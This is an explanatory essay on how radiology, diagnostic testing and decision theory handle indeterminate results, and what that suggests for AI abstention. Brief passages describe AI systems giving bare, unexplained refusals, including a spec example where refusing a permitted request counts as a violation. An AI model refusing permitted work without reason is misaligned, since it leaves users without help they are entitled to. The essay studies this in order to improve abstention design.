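# Indeterminate findings in professional reports and what they can teach AI about abstaining

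## What is an indeterminate finding, and how does it differ from a refusal?

An indeterminate finding is a result that leaves a question open even though the test worked. Radiologists, geneticists, forensic examiners and cytologists (who examine cells under a microscope) routinely get such findings and have standard categories for reporting them. AI systems face a similar problem when they cannot answer a question reliably. Researchers use the term abstention when a system withholds a definite answer, whatever the reason. A system with a binary refusal scheme can only answer or decline. A graded scheme would add several standard responses in between, roughly as the professions have done. It is an open question whether that would make AI systems more honest about their uncertainty, or more useful.

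When a US radiologist sees something on a mammogram that needs another look, they give the assessment "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation". The American College of Radiology's template for the patient's letter, the *Sample Lay Letter for Need Additional Imaging Evaluation*, tells the patient that her images showed a finding that needs extra views or an ultrasound, that most such findings are not cancer, and which number to call for an appointment. If she then asks a chatbot about her scan and it replies "I can't answer that", she learns only that she won't get an answer. She can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, her question lacks a detail, or a safety rule forbids the topic, so she doesn't know whether to rephrase, look elsewhere or drop the matter.

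The letter gives the reason the examiner cannot reach a conclusion, the likelihood of the feared answer, and the next step for the reader. A standard category can include any or all of these, with the likelihood given in words or as a percentage. US law requires the reason and the next step for an incomplete mammogram. Under the mammography rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the physician must state why no final assessment is possible and include recommendations for any further action. The rule doesn't require a likelihood for this category, and the letter gives only a rough one ("most").

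### Nondiagnostic, incomplete and indeterminate results

In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) distinguished three kinds of medical test result. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum standard for an adequate one. Intermediate and indeterminate results come from adequate tests and differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how often a result occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. An intermediate result has a ratio between those of a negative and a positive result. A strictly indeterminate result has a ratio of about 1, so the patient is about as likely to have the disease as before the test.

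Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, proposed a simpler division. They class uninterpretable results as invalid, and both intermediate and indeterminate results as valid. Clinicians commonly use "indeterminate" for any valid result that leaves the diagnosis unsettled, whatever its likelihood ratio. This broader sense is more useful for comparing professions.

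A nondiagnostic result is the invalid kind, in which the sample or image is too poor to interpret. For example, bacteria may overgrow a urine sample on a slow trip to the laboratory, or the appendix may lie where ultrasound cannot show it. Repeating the test often solves the problem. But Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart-valve ultrasound which found that heavily calcified valves were harder to image, so an unreadable image was itself a hint of heavy calcification.

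Repeating the same test does not resolve an indeterminate result. For example, doctors measure a hormone called brain natriuretic peptide in breathless patients to check for heart failure. In one scheme that Shinkins and colleagues list, a level below 167 nanograms per litre counts as no heart failure, a level above 462 counts as heart failure, and anything between is inconclusive. Measuring again would give about the same number, since the laboratory made no mistake the first time. The result is inconclusive because the levels of people with and without heart failure overlap, so a different test or more time would help.

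The incomplete result doesn't clearly fit either classification. It is closer to an unfinished report than to an uncertain one. The images can be technically fine, but the radiologist withholds a conclusion because specific information is missing and can name what it is, such as an extra view or the patient's mammograms from earlier years.

Published figures for indeterminate results depend on which of these distinctions the source draws. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, from the guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, uses "indeterminate" for everything that is neither positive nor negative, including biopsies with no cells in them, and cites frequencies of up to 40%. Banister, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulties with defining diagnostic accuracy study outcomes*, compared four imaging techniques for glaucoma in 943 people and classed 4 to 8% of the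 outputs as indeterminate, meaning poor images, artefacts, scans that the software failed to classify and patients who could not take the test. They labelled results on the edge of normal "borderline". So most of their "indeterminate" results were nondiagnostic, and a cytologist would use "indeterminate" for the results they called "borderline".

### Measuring a test that does not always answer

Shinkins and colleagues use a bladder cancer study by Blick and colleagues as their worked example, and it includes numbers for all the basic measures. Blick and colleagues used CT urography to scan the urinary tracts of patients at a hospital clinic, then checked the results against which patients proved to have cancer. They left out five scans that had failed for technical reasons, after checking that the failures were unrelated to the disease.

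| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

The first calculation uses only the definite results. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, is 130 of 138, or 94%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative, is 497 of 498, which rounds to 100%. Positive predictive value, the share of people with positive scans who have cancer, is 130 of 131, or 99%. Negative predictive value, the share of people with negative scans who do not have cancer, is 497 of 505, or 98%.

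This looks like a nearly perfect test, but Shinkins and colleagues object to the calculation because it drops 111 patients. Coverage, which they call test yield, is the share of cases that get a definite answer, here 636 of 747, or 85%. Selective risk is the error rate among those definite answers, here 9 of 636, or 1.4%. Neither figure means much alone, because an examiner can push selective risk close to zero by answering only the easiest cases, or reach perfect coverage by answering every case, however many answers are wrong.

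A study can instead count inconclusive scans according to what happens to the patients. If the scan were to replace flexible cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the bladder through a thin tube, people with inconclusive scans would still need a further, rigid cystoscopy, just like people with positive ones. Counting both groups as positive leaves sensitivity at 95% but lowers specificity to 83% and the positive predictive value from 99% to 58%. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) point out in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that leaving out inconclusive results also skews the sample, because people with intermediate results may be on their way from healthy to diseased, and without them a study contains only the clear cases. Such omissions are hard to detect because many studies never mention inconclusive results. Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35%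 of 1,156 studies of test accuracy reported them adequately.

In the middle row of the table, 10 of the 111 patients with an inconclusive scan had cancer, or 9%, compared with 148 of all 747 patients, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.4, so the result is intermediate in Simel and colleagues' terms, and it's mildly good news. Yet the next step is the same as after a positive scan, because a 9% chance of cancer is too high to ignore. A patient who heard only "you need a cystoscopy" would probably fear the worst, and one who heard only "9%" might skip the procedure. This is a good reason to treat likelihood and next step as separate parts of a category.

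Once a category carries a likelihood, someone has to check its calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. A radiologist who had told each of the 111 patients that the chance of cancer was about 9% would have been well calibrated, since 10 of them had it. An estimate of 30% would have been far too high, because it predicts about 33 cancers. But good calibration doesn't make an estimate useful. A radiologist could skip the scan, tell all 747 patients "20%", and be perfectly calibrated without helping any of them.

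### Four reasons for an AI system to decline

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention in language models, sort the grounds for declining by the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The query heading covers two situations that call for different replies, so it is worth splitting. That makes four reasons:

- The model does not know. Somebody has the answer, but the model's training did not supply it, for instance because the event happened after the training data ended.
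- The question lacks information. Nobody can judge whether a dose is safe without the name of the drug.
- No answer exists. The question concerns an invented person, or something beyond what anyone could find out.
- The request is unsafe. An answer might endanger someone or expose private information.

A question that lacks information resembles an incomplete mammogram, because in both cases the fix is to identify what is missing and ask for it. A gap in the model's knowledge is closest to an indeterminate result, but the match is loose because a better model or a search engine might settle the question at once. A safety refusal has no counterpart among the medical categories, since it is a decision about whether to help, and the model may be able to answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data and in deployed models, begins its classification by separating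 refusals made because the model cannot answer from those made because it should not.

Wen and colleagues also write the decision as a formula, which makes it easy to see where the reason gets lost. For a query *x* and a draft response *y*, the system computes a score *a* for whether the query is answerable, a score *c* for the model's confidence, and a score *h* for agreement with human values. Each has a threshold *θ*:

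*r*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *a*(*x*) < *θ*ₐ or *c*(*x*, *y*) < *θ*_c or *h*(*x*, *y*) < *θ*_h, and 0 otherwise.

The system abstains when *r* is 1. The formula reduces three scores to a single yes or no, so a designer who passes on only *r* discards the reason for abstaining when the user needs it. Wen and colleagues do not recommend bare refusals, however, and their definition of abstention includes hedged answers and answers that lay out several perspectives.

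Real language models don't usually compute three tidy scores, so it matters whether the reason for a refusal exists anywhere inside them. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find a phone number. One version concerns a fictional target, so the model cannot know the answer, and another concerns a real and sensitive target, so the model should not give the answer. Each is paired with a similar prompt that is answerable. The researchers ran the prompts through three small open models and a retuned version of each, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it produces a reply. For each type of refusal, they subtracted the activations for the answerable prompt from those for the refused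 prompt and averaged the differences over all the sets to get a "refusal direction".

The two directions overlapped heavily, with a cosine similarity that peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 depending on the model (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above guessing. The two types of refusal separated mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms first and the grounds for it later.

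If that is right, a model has the information it needs to label its refusals honestly, though the shared machinery suggests that it could easily mix up the two kinds. Son and colleagues tested only clear cases. They kept only prompts that all six models refused as intended, which removes the borderline requests where a wrong label seems most likely. Their knowledge refusals also involve fictional or unsupported targets, so the experiment cannot separate cases where the model does not know the answer from cases where no answer exists.

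The wording of a refusal often gives the user little help. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) marks the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that" as correct when a user asks whether the model's confidential instructions contain a certain word. It marks the same reply as a violation when a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles but the developer has allowed only metric units. In that case, the model should mention the restriction and give the distance in kilometres.

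Current models often give reasons for refusing, at least when requests are harmful. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, lack of capacity, policy, or ethics. Most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons, and the refusals often included a safer alternative, which is a kind of next step. They also cite research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Because all the test requests were harmful, the results cannot show how models explain a lack of knowledge.

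Developers have a case for leaving some refusals unexplained, because an explanation can reveal what the model is protecting, as in OpenAI's example of the confidential instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining where that seems prudent, as long as it is open about not helping. A physician who files an incomplete mammogram may not withhold the reason. The case for silence also doesn't apply to the other three reasons, since a model gives away no secret by admitting that it lacks a fact or needs a detail. But if models explained every refusal except the sensitive ones, users would soon learn what an unexplained refusal meant.

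## When is "I cannot tell" the best answer?

"I cannot tell" is the best answer only when it leads to something better than acting on the best guess. Being unsure is not enough to justify a middle category. A doctor who thinks a patient has only a 30% chance of a deadly infection should still prescribe the drug for it if the drug is cheap and safe. Two results from decision theory give the exact conditions, one for when a doctor should test and one for when a machine should answer.

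### Treat, test or leave alone

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test first and treat only if the test is positive. The choice depends on *p*, the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease.

Suppose at first that no test exists. Let *b* be what a sick patient gains from treatment and *l* what a healthy patient loses by it, in the same units. Treating has an expected value of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*l*, and withholding treatment has a value of 0. Treatment is therefore better when

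*p* > *l*/(*l* + *b*).

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which the expected benefit of treating equals the expected harm. If treatment gives a sick patient 9 units of benefit and does a healthy patient 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 10%. On average, of every ten patients treated at that threshold, one is sick and gains 9 units, while the nine healthy patients lose 9 units between them.

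A perfect test with a burden of 0.2 units, in money, discomfort or risk, adds a third option. Only the sick are then treated, so testing has an expected value of 9*p* − 0.2. Testing is better than withholding treatment when 9*p* is more than 0.2, or *p* is above about 2.2%. It is better than immediate treatment when its burden is less than the expected harm to the healthy, 1 − *p*, so when *p* is below 80%. Pauker and Kassirer call the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold.

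| Probability of disease | Withhold treatment | Test first | Treat at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −0.11 | −0.9 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 0 | 7.9 | 8 |

The test is more useful at 10%, where the doctor has no reason to prefer treating or withholding treatment, than at 50%, where the doctor is most uncertain. It adds 0.7 units over the next best choice at 10%, but only 0.3 at 50%, because treatment is already a good choice there.

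Real tests make mistakes, which narrows the range. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the general formulas. For a test with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and cost *t*:

testing threshold = ((1 − *Sp*)*l* + *t*) / ((1 − *Sp*)*l* + *Se*·*b*)

test-treatment threshold = (*Sp*·*l* − *t*) / (*Sp*·*l* + (1 − *Se*)*b*)

With a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and the same loss of 0.2 units from testing, testing is best when the probability of disease is between 3.7% and 39%. The upper limit is much lower because each sick patient with a false negative now loses 9 units of benefit.

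A higher cost also narrows the range. If the perfect test costs 0.9, the lower limit is 0.9/9, or 10%, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.9, also 10%, so the range vanishes. (For the 90% test, it vanishes at a cost of 0.72.) The doctor is as unsure as before but should now treat above 10% and withhold treatment below it. So in this model, a middle category is useful only if there is a worthwhile next step. The model counts only the treatment decision, so it ignores any other value patients might place on hearing that their doctor is unsure.

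This can happen in practice. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated the thresholds for patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso, where official guidance was to test first. In the rainy season, malaria caused 63% of fevers in children under five. The test cost €0.71, which was too much for it to be worth using at any probability of malaria. It would have had to cost less than €0.44. They recommended treating these children without a test.

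For older children and adults in the same season, the probability was 25%, and the right choice depended on prices. Ignoring costs, testing was best between 3% and 61%, so these patients should have been tested. When Bisoffi and colleagues included costs, the test was no longer worth its price, and 25% was below the 52.5% threshold for treating with the standard drugs. A cheaper drug combination lowered that threshold to about 10%, so patients should have received it without a test. The calculations with costs used a value of €3,150 per death averted, and a much higher value would make the test worthwhile again for this group.

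### The price of a wrong answer

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the corresponding rule for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, when it may also decline a case. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If *p* is now the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above 0 when *p*(1 + *L*) is more than *L*, so the classifier should answer only when

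*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the classifier should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, it should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, and if a wrong answer loses 9, only when it is more than 90% likely.

The rule often appears with a penalty for abstaining as well as for errors. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets a penalty of 1 for an error and *c* for abstaining, and the classifier answers only when its top probability exceeds 1 − *c*. This is the same rule with *c* = 1/(1 + *L*), so a penalty of *L* = 4 corresponds to *c* = 0.2.

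Researchers now apply the formula to language models. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to grade systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It notes that ordinary accuracy scoring sets the penalty to 0, so guessing is always worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. (It gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula yields 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes.) Developers can also use the formula as a reward in training.

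A stricter threshold reduces both errors and coverage, and each further increase withholds more right answers for every wrong one it avoids. When a classifier raises its threshold from 80% to 81%, it withholds about four more right answers for each wrong one. Around 95%, it withholds about 19. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rates at different thresholds.

All of this assumes the probabilities are correct. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, the scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its chance of being right. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 70% of them right. With a penalty of 9, it will answer them all and lose an average of 2 points per question, when abstaining would have scored 0. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives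 the best balance of errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The formula also gives every abstention the same score, whereas in Pauker and Kassirer's model the value of holding off depends on what the doctor can do next. Chow's rule can include this value. If an abstention is worth *v* points to the user, the threshold becomes (*L* + *v*)/(1 + *L*). Suppose the penalty *L* is 4. If the system abstains by naming the missing detail or a better source, and that is worth half a point, it should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. If it can only give a bare refusal that wastes the user's time, and that is worth minus half a point, it should answer above 70%. A system that can abstain helpfully should therefore abstain more often than one that can only refuse.

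### Middle results as evidence

An intermediate result can change the probability of disease, sometimes by a lot. Researchers can measure this change by giving each level of result its own likelihood ratio, as *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* does for ranges of test values. In Blick and colleagues' bladder cancer study, the ratio was 0.07 for a negative scan, 0.40 for an inconclusive one, and over 500 for a positive one, though the last figure is rough because it rests on a single false positive. Nobody can calculate the ratio for intermediate results if a study leaves them out, and *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* recommends expanding the usual four-cell table to six cells to keep them.

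To use a likelihood ratio, a doctor converts the probability of disease to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. Suppose a patient's history puts the chance of bladder cancer at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. An inconclusive scan multiplies the odds by 0.40, which gives a probability of 0.40/1.40, or 29%. For a patient who starts at 5%, the same scan lowers the chance to 2%. (This assumes the ratio is the same for both patients, which is only roughly true.) Both patients get the same report, but the first is about fourteen times as likely to have cancer.

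A middle result can also raise the probability of disease. Doctors who suspect rheumatoid arthritis often measure antibodies called anti-CCP. *Autoantibodies in Rheumatoid Arthritis*, a review, describes a study that split the results of one such test into three levels. The likelihood ratio was about 5 for the middle level and 27.7 for the top one. If a patient has a 20% probability of the disease before the test, a middle result raises it to about 55% and a top result to 87%. A pooled analysis that divided results only into positive and negative found a ratio of about 12.5 for a positive result. That ratio would raise the same patient's probability to 76%, which is too high for a middle result and too low for a top one.

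A result close to a test's cut-off usually still makes one answer more likely than the other. D-dimer is a blood marker that doctors use to rule out clots in the lungs. In *Interpreting Near‐Threshold Age‐Adjusted D‐Dimer for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, Yıldırım, Bektaş and colleagues (2026) studied 979 patients aged 50 or over who had both the blood test and a scan. Of the 130 with results near the cut-off, 10 (7.7%) had a clot, compared with 17.9% of the rest. That works out to a likelihood ratio of about 0.42. Doctors set the D-dimer cut-off low to miss few clots, so a result near it is mildly reassuring.

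But the average hides differences between patients. Among those near the cut-off, 2 of the 51 patients in their fifties had a clot, compared with 2 of the 7 aged 80 or over. These numbers are too small for reliable rates. The study also left out everyone who did not have a scan, so the risk among all patients who get the blood test is probably lower.

The designers of a test can choose how many patients get an intermediate result. *A Multi-mRNA Host-Response Molecular Blood Test* shows this with example calculations for a blood test for infection and sepsis, assuming that half the patients have the condition. When the likelihood ratio for a "very unlikely" result is 0.15, 87% of the patients who get that result are free of the condition. Tightening the ratio to 0.05 raises this to 95%, but the share of patients who get that result falls from 44% to 19%. Most of the patients who no longer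 get it move into less informative bands. Chow described the same trade-off between errors and abstentions.

### Categories or probabilities?

If the underlying quantity is a probability, why report a category at all? In the heart failure scheme described earlier, hormone levels of 170 and 460 are both "inconclusive", while 166 counts as "no heart failure", although 170 is much closer to 166 than to 460. Shinkins and colleagues accept that dividing a continuous scale always loses information. They also cite the argument that this loss brings no benefit in statistical models that combine several measurements to predict a disease.

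Reducing a graded test result to yes or no can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a doctor already thinks a disease is 60% likely. A reading slightly below the usual cut-off shouldn't change the doctor's mind, so a test that reports only "positive" or "negative" may look pointless. But a very low reading might change it. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating graded tests as yes-or-no tests narrows the range in which testing seems worthwhile, so doctors test too little.

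A fixed category also can't suit every patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study that asked clinicians what they would do for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their answers implied that testing was best when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8% and 97% for a stable hospital patient, but only between 0.08% and 23% for an unstable one. By those thresholds, if the probability is 30%, the stable patient should be tested and the unstable patient should start treatment at once. A laboratory that doesn't know the patient's condition can't put the right next step on the report, but it can give a likelihood that the doctor can use to decide.

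The main reply is that readers have few actions to choose from. Simel, Samsa and Matchar (1993), in *Likelihood ratios for continuous test results*, point out that different values can lead to the same action, and recommend choosing the report format that fits the decisions doctors face. Chow's rule supports this. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that when the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%. Shinkins and colleagues, though concerned about lost information, say that some division into categories is "usually helpful" when doctors interpret a single continuous test.

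A bare probability also leaves each reader to choose a threshold for acting on it, and people choose very different ones. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis of the lungs was about 2 to 3%, whereas clinicians asked for their own threshold said 20 to 50%. If a report gave only a probability of 10%, most of these clinicians would withhold a treatment that the calculations favour. A category with a recommended next step lets experts set the threshold once, in advance.

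But that also makes the category depend on the experts' values. The clinicians may not have been mistaken, since many of them weighed harm they cause by treating more heavily than harm they allow by not treating. In a small study in Rwanda, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

I think the case for categories is strong when most readers face the same few choices and the category boundaries lie where the best choice changes. It is much weaker when the boundaries only mark where the examiner becomes unsure. In either case, a report can give the likelihood alongside the category, so that a doctor with an unusual patient or other evidence can still calculate the best choice. Radiologists come close to doing this with "probably benign", a category they reserve for mammogram findings with no more than a 2% chance of cancer.

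## What do "incomplete" and "probably benign" mean on a mammogram report?

Both phrases come from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology publishes. Radiologists in many countries use its seven categories to report mammograms. The likelihoods of cancer in this table follow the Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Management of Mammography Results*.

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Usual next step |
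|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | None given | More imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
| 1 | Negative | No evidence of cancer | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | No evidence of cancer | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another scan in six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |
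| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proven | Certain | Treatment, usually surgery |

A "probably benign" report, unlike an "incomplete" one, gives a final assessment. The radiologist thinks the finding is almost certainly harmless but wants to check that it doesn't change. BI-RADS has no final category that means "cannot tell", so a finding that still looks ambiguous after a full set of images goes in category 4, which covers nearly the whole range of doubt about whether a finding is cancer. The next step is to take a tissue sample.

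The advice changes from waiting to having a biopsy at the 2% boundary, which works much like Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds. Radiologists can also divide category 4 into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C (above 50%), which changes the stated likelihood but not the basic advice.

The likelihood of cancer and the recommended next step usually match, but since its fifth edition, in 2013, BI-RADS has let radiologists separate them. The American College of Radiology's *BIRADS Atlas Preface* gives the example of a small group of calcium specks with no more than a 2% chance of cancer. If the patient or her doctor insists on a biopsy, the radiologist can still report the specks as "probably benign" and doesn't have to exaggerate the risk to justify the procedure.

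### Two kinds of incomplete report

A radiologist who needs new images has to call the patient back for extra views or an ultrasound. If the radiologist needs old images instead, perhaps from another hospital, the patient may not have to do anything. Old images help because a lump that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one.

US reports did not always make this difference clear. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates mammography, had a single incomplete category in its rules, "Need additional imaging evaluation". From 2003 it also allowed the wording "Need additional imaging evaluation and/or prior mammograms for comparison", as it explained in answers to questions from the American College of Radiology. A doctor who read "and/or" could not tell whether the radiologist needed more imaging, prior mammograms or both.

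The FDA's *Mammography Quality Standards Act* (2023), a rule revision that took effect on 10 September 2024, added a separate category for reports that depend on earlier images. Radiologists now label an incomplete assessment either "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation" or "Incomplete: Need prior mammograms for comparison".

The deadlines also differ. When the radiologist needs earlier mammograms, the facility must issue a follow-up report within 30 days, whether or not the images arrive. The FDA's *Important Information*, a summary of the new rules, notes that facilities must transfer mammograms within 15 days of a request, which should usually leave time for the comparison. When the radiologist needs more imaging, the follow-up report has no deadline, probably because its timing depends on when the patient comes back. If the new results are ready within 30 days of the original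 mammogram, the facility can send her one letter about both examinations.

The 30-day rule prevents a report from staying incomplete indefinitely when another hospital has lost a file. But in its original form, it required the radiologist to choose one of five final categories, from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy". If the old mammograms arrived and showed that a mass was new, the radiologist would want extra views before judging it, but could not ask for them in the follow-up report. The FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard #25* (2024) fixed this seven weeks after the rules took effect by letting radiologists mark the follow-up report "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation". Every facility under the rules can use this option, and it has no expiry date.

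The change makes follow-up reports more honest, since radiologists no longer have to reach a conclusion without the images they need. But it also weakens the deadline, because a woman can wait 30 days for a comparison and then receive another incomplete report with no time limit. She is still better off than before in one respect, because she now knows she has to make an appointment.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) adopted the split for all types of breast imaging. Both versions are still category 0, so a doctor can't tell from the number alone what is missing. This matters little in the US, where the rules require the words and make the number optional, according to the American College of Radiology's *Mammography FAQ* (2024).

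### What the extra imaging finds

Extra imaging clears most women. *Diagnostic accuracy of supplemental three-dimensional breast ultrasound* (den Dekker, Broeders and colleagues, 2024) reports on 501 women in the Netherlands with a category 0 result from screening. Each had a three-dimensional mammogram and an ultrasound of the area in question, plus an experimental ultrasound scan of both breasts. Radiologists then gave each woman a final category.

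| Result after extra imaging | Women | Breast cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or benign | 341 (68%) | 0 |
| Probably benign | 76 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Suspicious | 72 (14%) | 29 (40%) |
| Highly suggestive of malignancy | 12 (2%) | 12 (100%) |

The zero in the top row does not rule out cancers that the imaging missed, because Den Dekker and colleagues counted the 341 women as cancer-free based on their imaging and sent them back to routine screening. This is an example of verification bias, which arises when researchers check the true status of only some cases, usually the more suspicious ones.

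Of the 501 women, 44 (8.8%) had breast cancer, more than four times the limit for "probably benign". So "incomplete" can be the more worrying of the two results, although it sounds administrative. The Dutch rate was this high even without the most suspicious-looking mammograms, because radiologists there can refer women directly from screening with a category 4 or 5.

BI-RADS gives no likelihood of cancer for category 0. It would be hard to choose one that held everywhere, because when radiologists call women back more readily, a smaller share of those women are likely to have cancer. In the Netherlands, about 1.1% of women who attend screening get a category 0 result. *Evaluation of breast cancer screening indicators in the female population* reports a share of 6.7% among 807,430 women in Brazil in 2018. An audit in southern Jordan, *Diagnostic Performance and Geographic Variation in Mammography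 Services*, found category 0 results in 21.6% of 592 examinations, though 40% of those examinations were diagnostic rather than screening.

### Why doubt is not a reason for "probably benign"

The 2% limit comes from studies of particular findings. *Inappropriate Use of BI-RADS Category 3* credits five major studies from 1987 to 2001. In a review of the category, Lee, Talati and colleagues (2018), in *BI-RADS 3*, list the three findings that qualify on a mammogram:

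- a single group of round calcium specks
- a single solid mass with no calcium and a smooth, well-defined edge, at least 75% of which is visible
- a focal asymmetry, which is a patch of denser tissue that shows up in two views but has no distinct outline, with no calcium or distortion around it

The radiologist must also complete the extra imaging before assigning category 3. Lee and colleagues say that a lesion does not belong in this category if it is indeterminate or has worrying features.

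The figure of less than 2% applies to these findings. Nobody has shown that it also holds for masses that a radiologist puts in category 3 because they are hard to judge. The risk can be far higher even when a finding looks harmless. Michaels, Birdwell and colleagues (2016) report in *Assessment and Management of Challenging BI-RADS Category 3 Mammographic Lesions* that a new or growing focal asymmetry has about a 13% chance of being cancer if it is found at screening and 27% if it is found at a diagnostic examination. In one of the studies they cite, 9 of 16 "probably benign" lesions that progressed during follow-up were cancer.

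Waiting must also be safe, so the Radiological Society of North America's *Six-Month Follow-Up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* adds a second condition to the 2% limit, which is that any cancer present is unlikely to spread before the next scan. The patient normally has scans 6, 12 and 24 months after the finding. If it stays the same for two years, the radiologist can reclassify it as benign. If it grows or starts to look suspicious, she has a biopsy. Waiting works as a test only because cancers tend to change and harmless lumps mostly don't.

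BI-RADS also allows radiologists to use category 3 for other findings if their own experience justifies waiting. Michaels and colleagues give examples such as calcium that is probably in a blood vessel, or a finding that is hard to compare with earlier images because the hospital changed its equipment. This flexibility is sensible, but the 2% risk is then the radiologist's estimate rather than a result from the original studies.

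### What happens to "probably benign" findings

The classic evidence that waiting is safe comes from a 1991 study by the radiologist Edward Sickles of 3,184 consecutive "probably benign" findings that were too small or too deep to feel. Patients were supposed to have four follow-up mammograms over about three years. Sickles learned the outcome of every case, even when patients skipped appointments, so cancers among dropouts were counted too. Only 17 findings (0.5%) proved to be cancer. All 17 were at the earliest stages, and in 15 of them the mammogram changed before anyone could feel a lump. None of the 17 women had a known recurrence after a median of five years.

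The largest study, by Wendie Berg and colleagues, found a rate much closer to the limit. It used the National Mammography Database, which collects results from hospitals and clinics across the US. According to *6-month follow-up effective for BI-RADS 3 mammo findings* (2020), from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 810 of the 43,628 women with a "probably benign" finding after screening (1.86%) had cancer. Only 11% of the women had a biopsy, so the category spared most of them the procedure. Of those who did, about one in six had cancer.

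These figures leave out 1,574 women who had a biopsy straight away. Physician's Weekly (2020) reports that 72 of them (4.6%) had cancer. Including them raises the overall rate to only 1.95%.

A larger gap is that the women in almost half of the "probably benign" cases in the database had no follow-up at all, so Berg and colleagues had to exclude them. If none of those women had cancer, the true cancer rate would be about 1%. If they had cancer twice as often as the women who returned, it would be about 2.8%, well above the limit. Both extremes are unlikely, but the study cannot rule them out.

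Smaller studies have the same weakness. *A Single-Center Audit of BI-RADS 3 Assessment Category Utilization in Mammography* (2023) reviewed a year of cases at one institution. *Outcome of Imaging and Biopsy of BI-RADS Category 3 Lesions* (Polat, Merchant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed three years of findings from mammograms, ultrasound or both. *Evaluating the Efficacy of 6-Month Follow-Ups for BI-RADS 3 Lesions* (Chansangrat and Keeratibharat) studied women in Thailand with normal mammograms and a "probably benign" finding on ultrasound.

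| Study | Category 3 cases | Follow-up | Cancer among cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Single-Center Audit* | 517 women | 32.5% dropped out | 6 of 349 (1.7%) |
| Polat and colleagues | 2,319 lesions | Of those due for follow-up, 16.7% had every scan and 30.6% had none | 5 of 783 (0.6%) |
| Chansangrat and Keeratibharat | 2,907 women | 40% completed two years | 8 of 1,163 (0.7%) |

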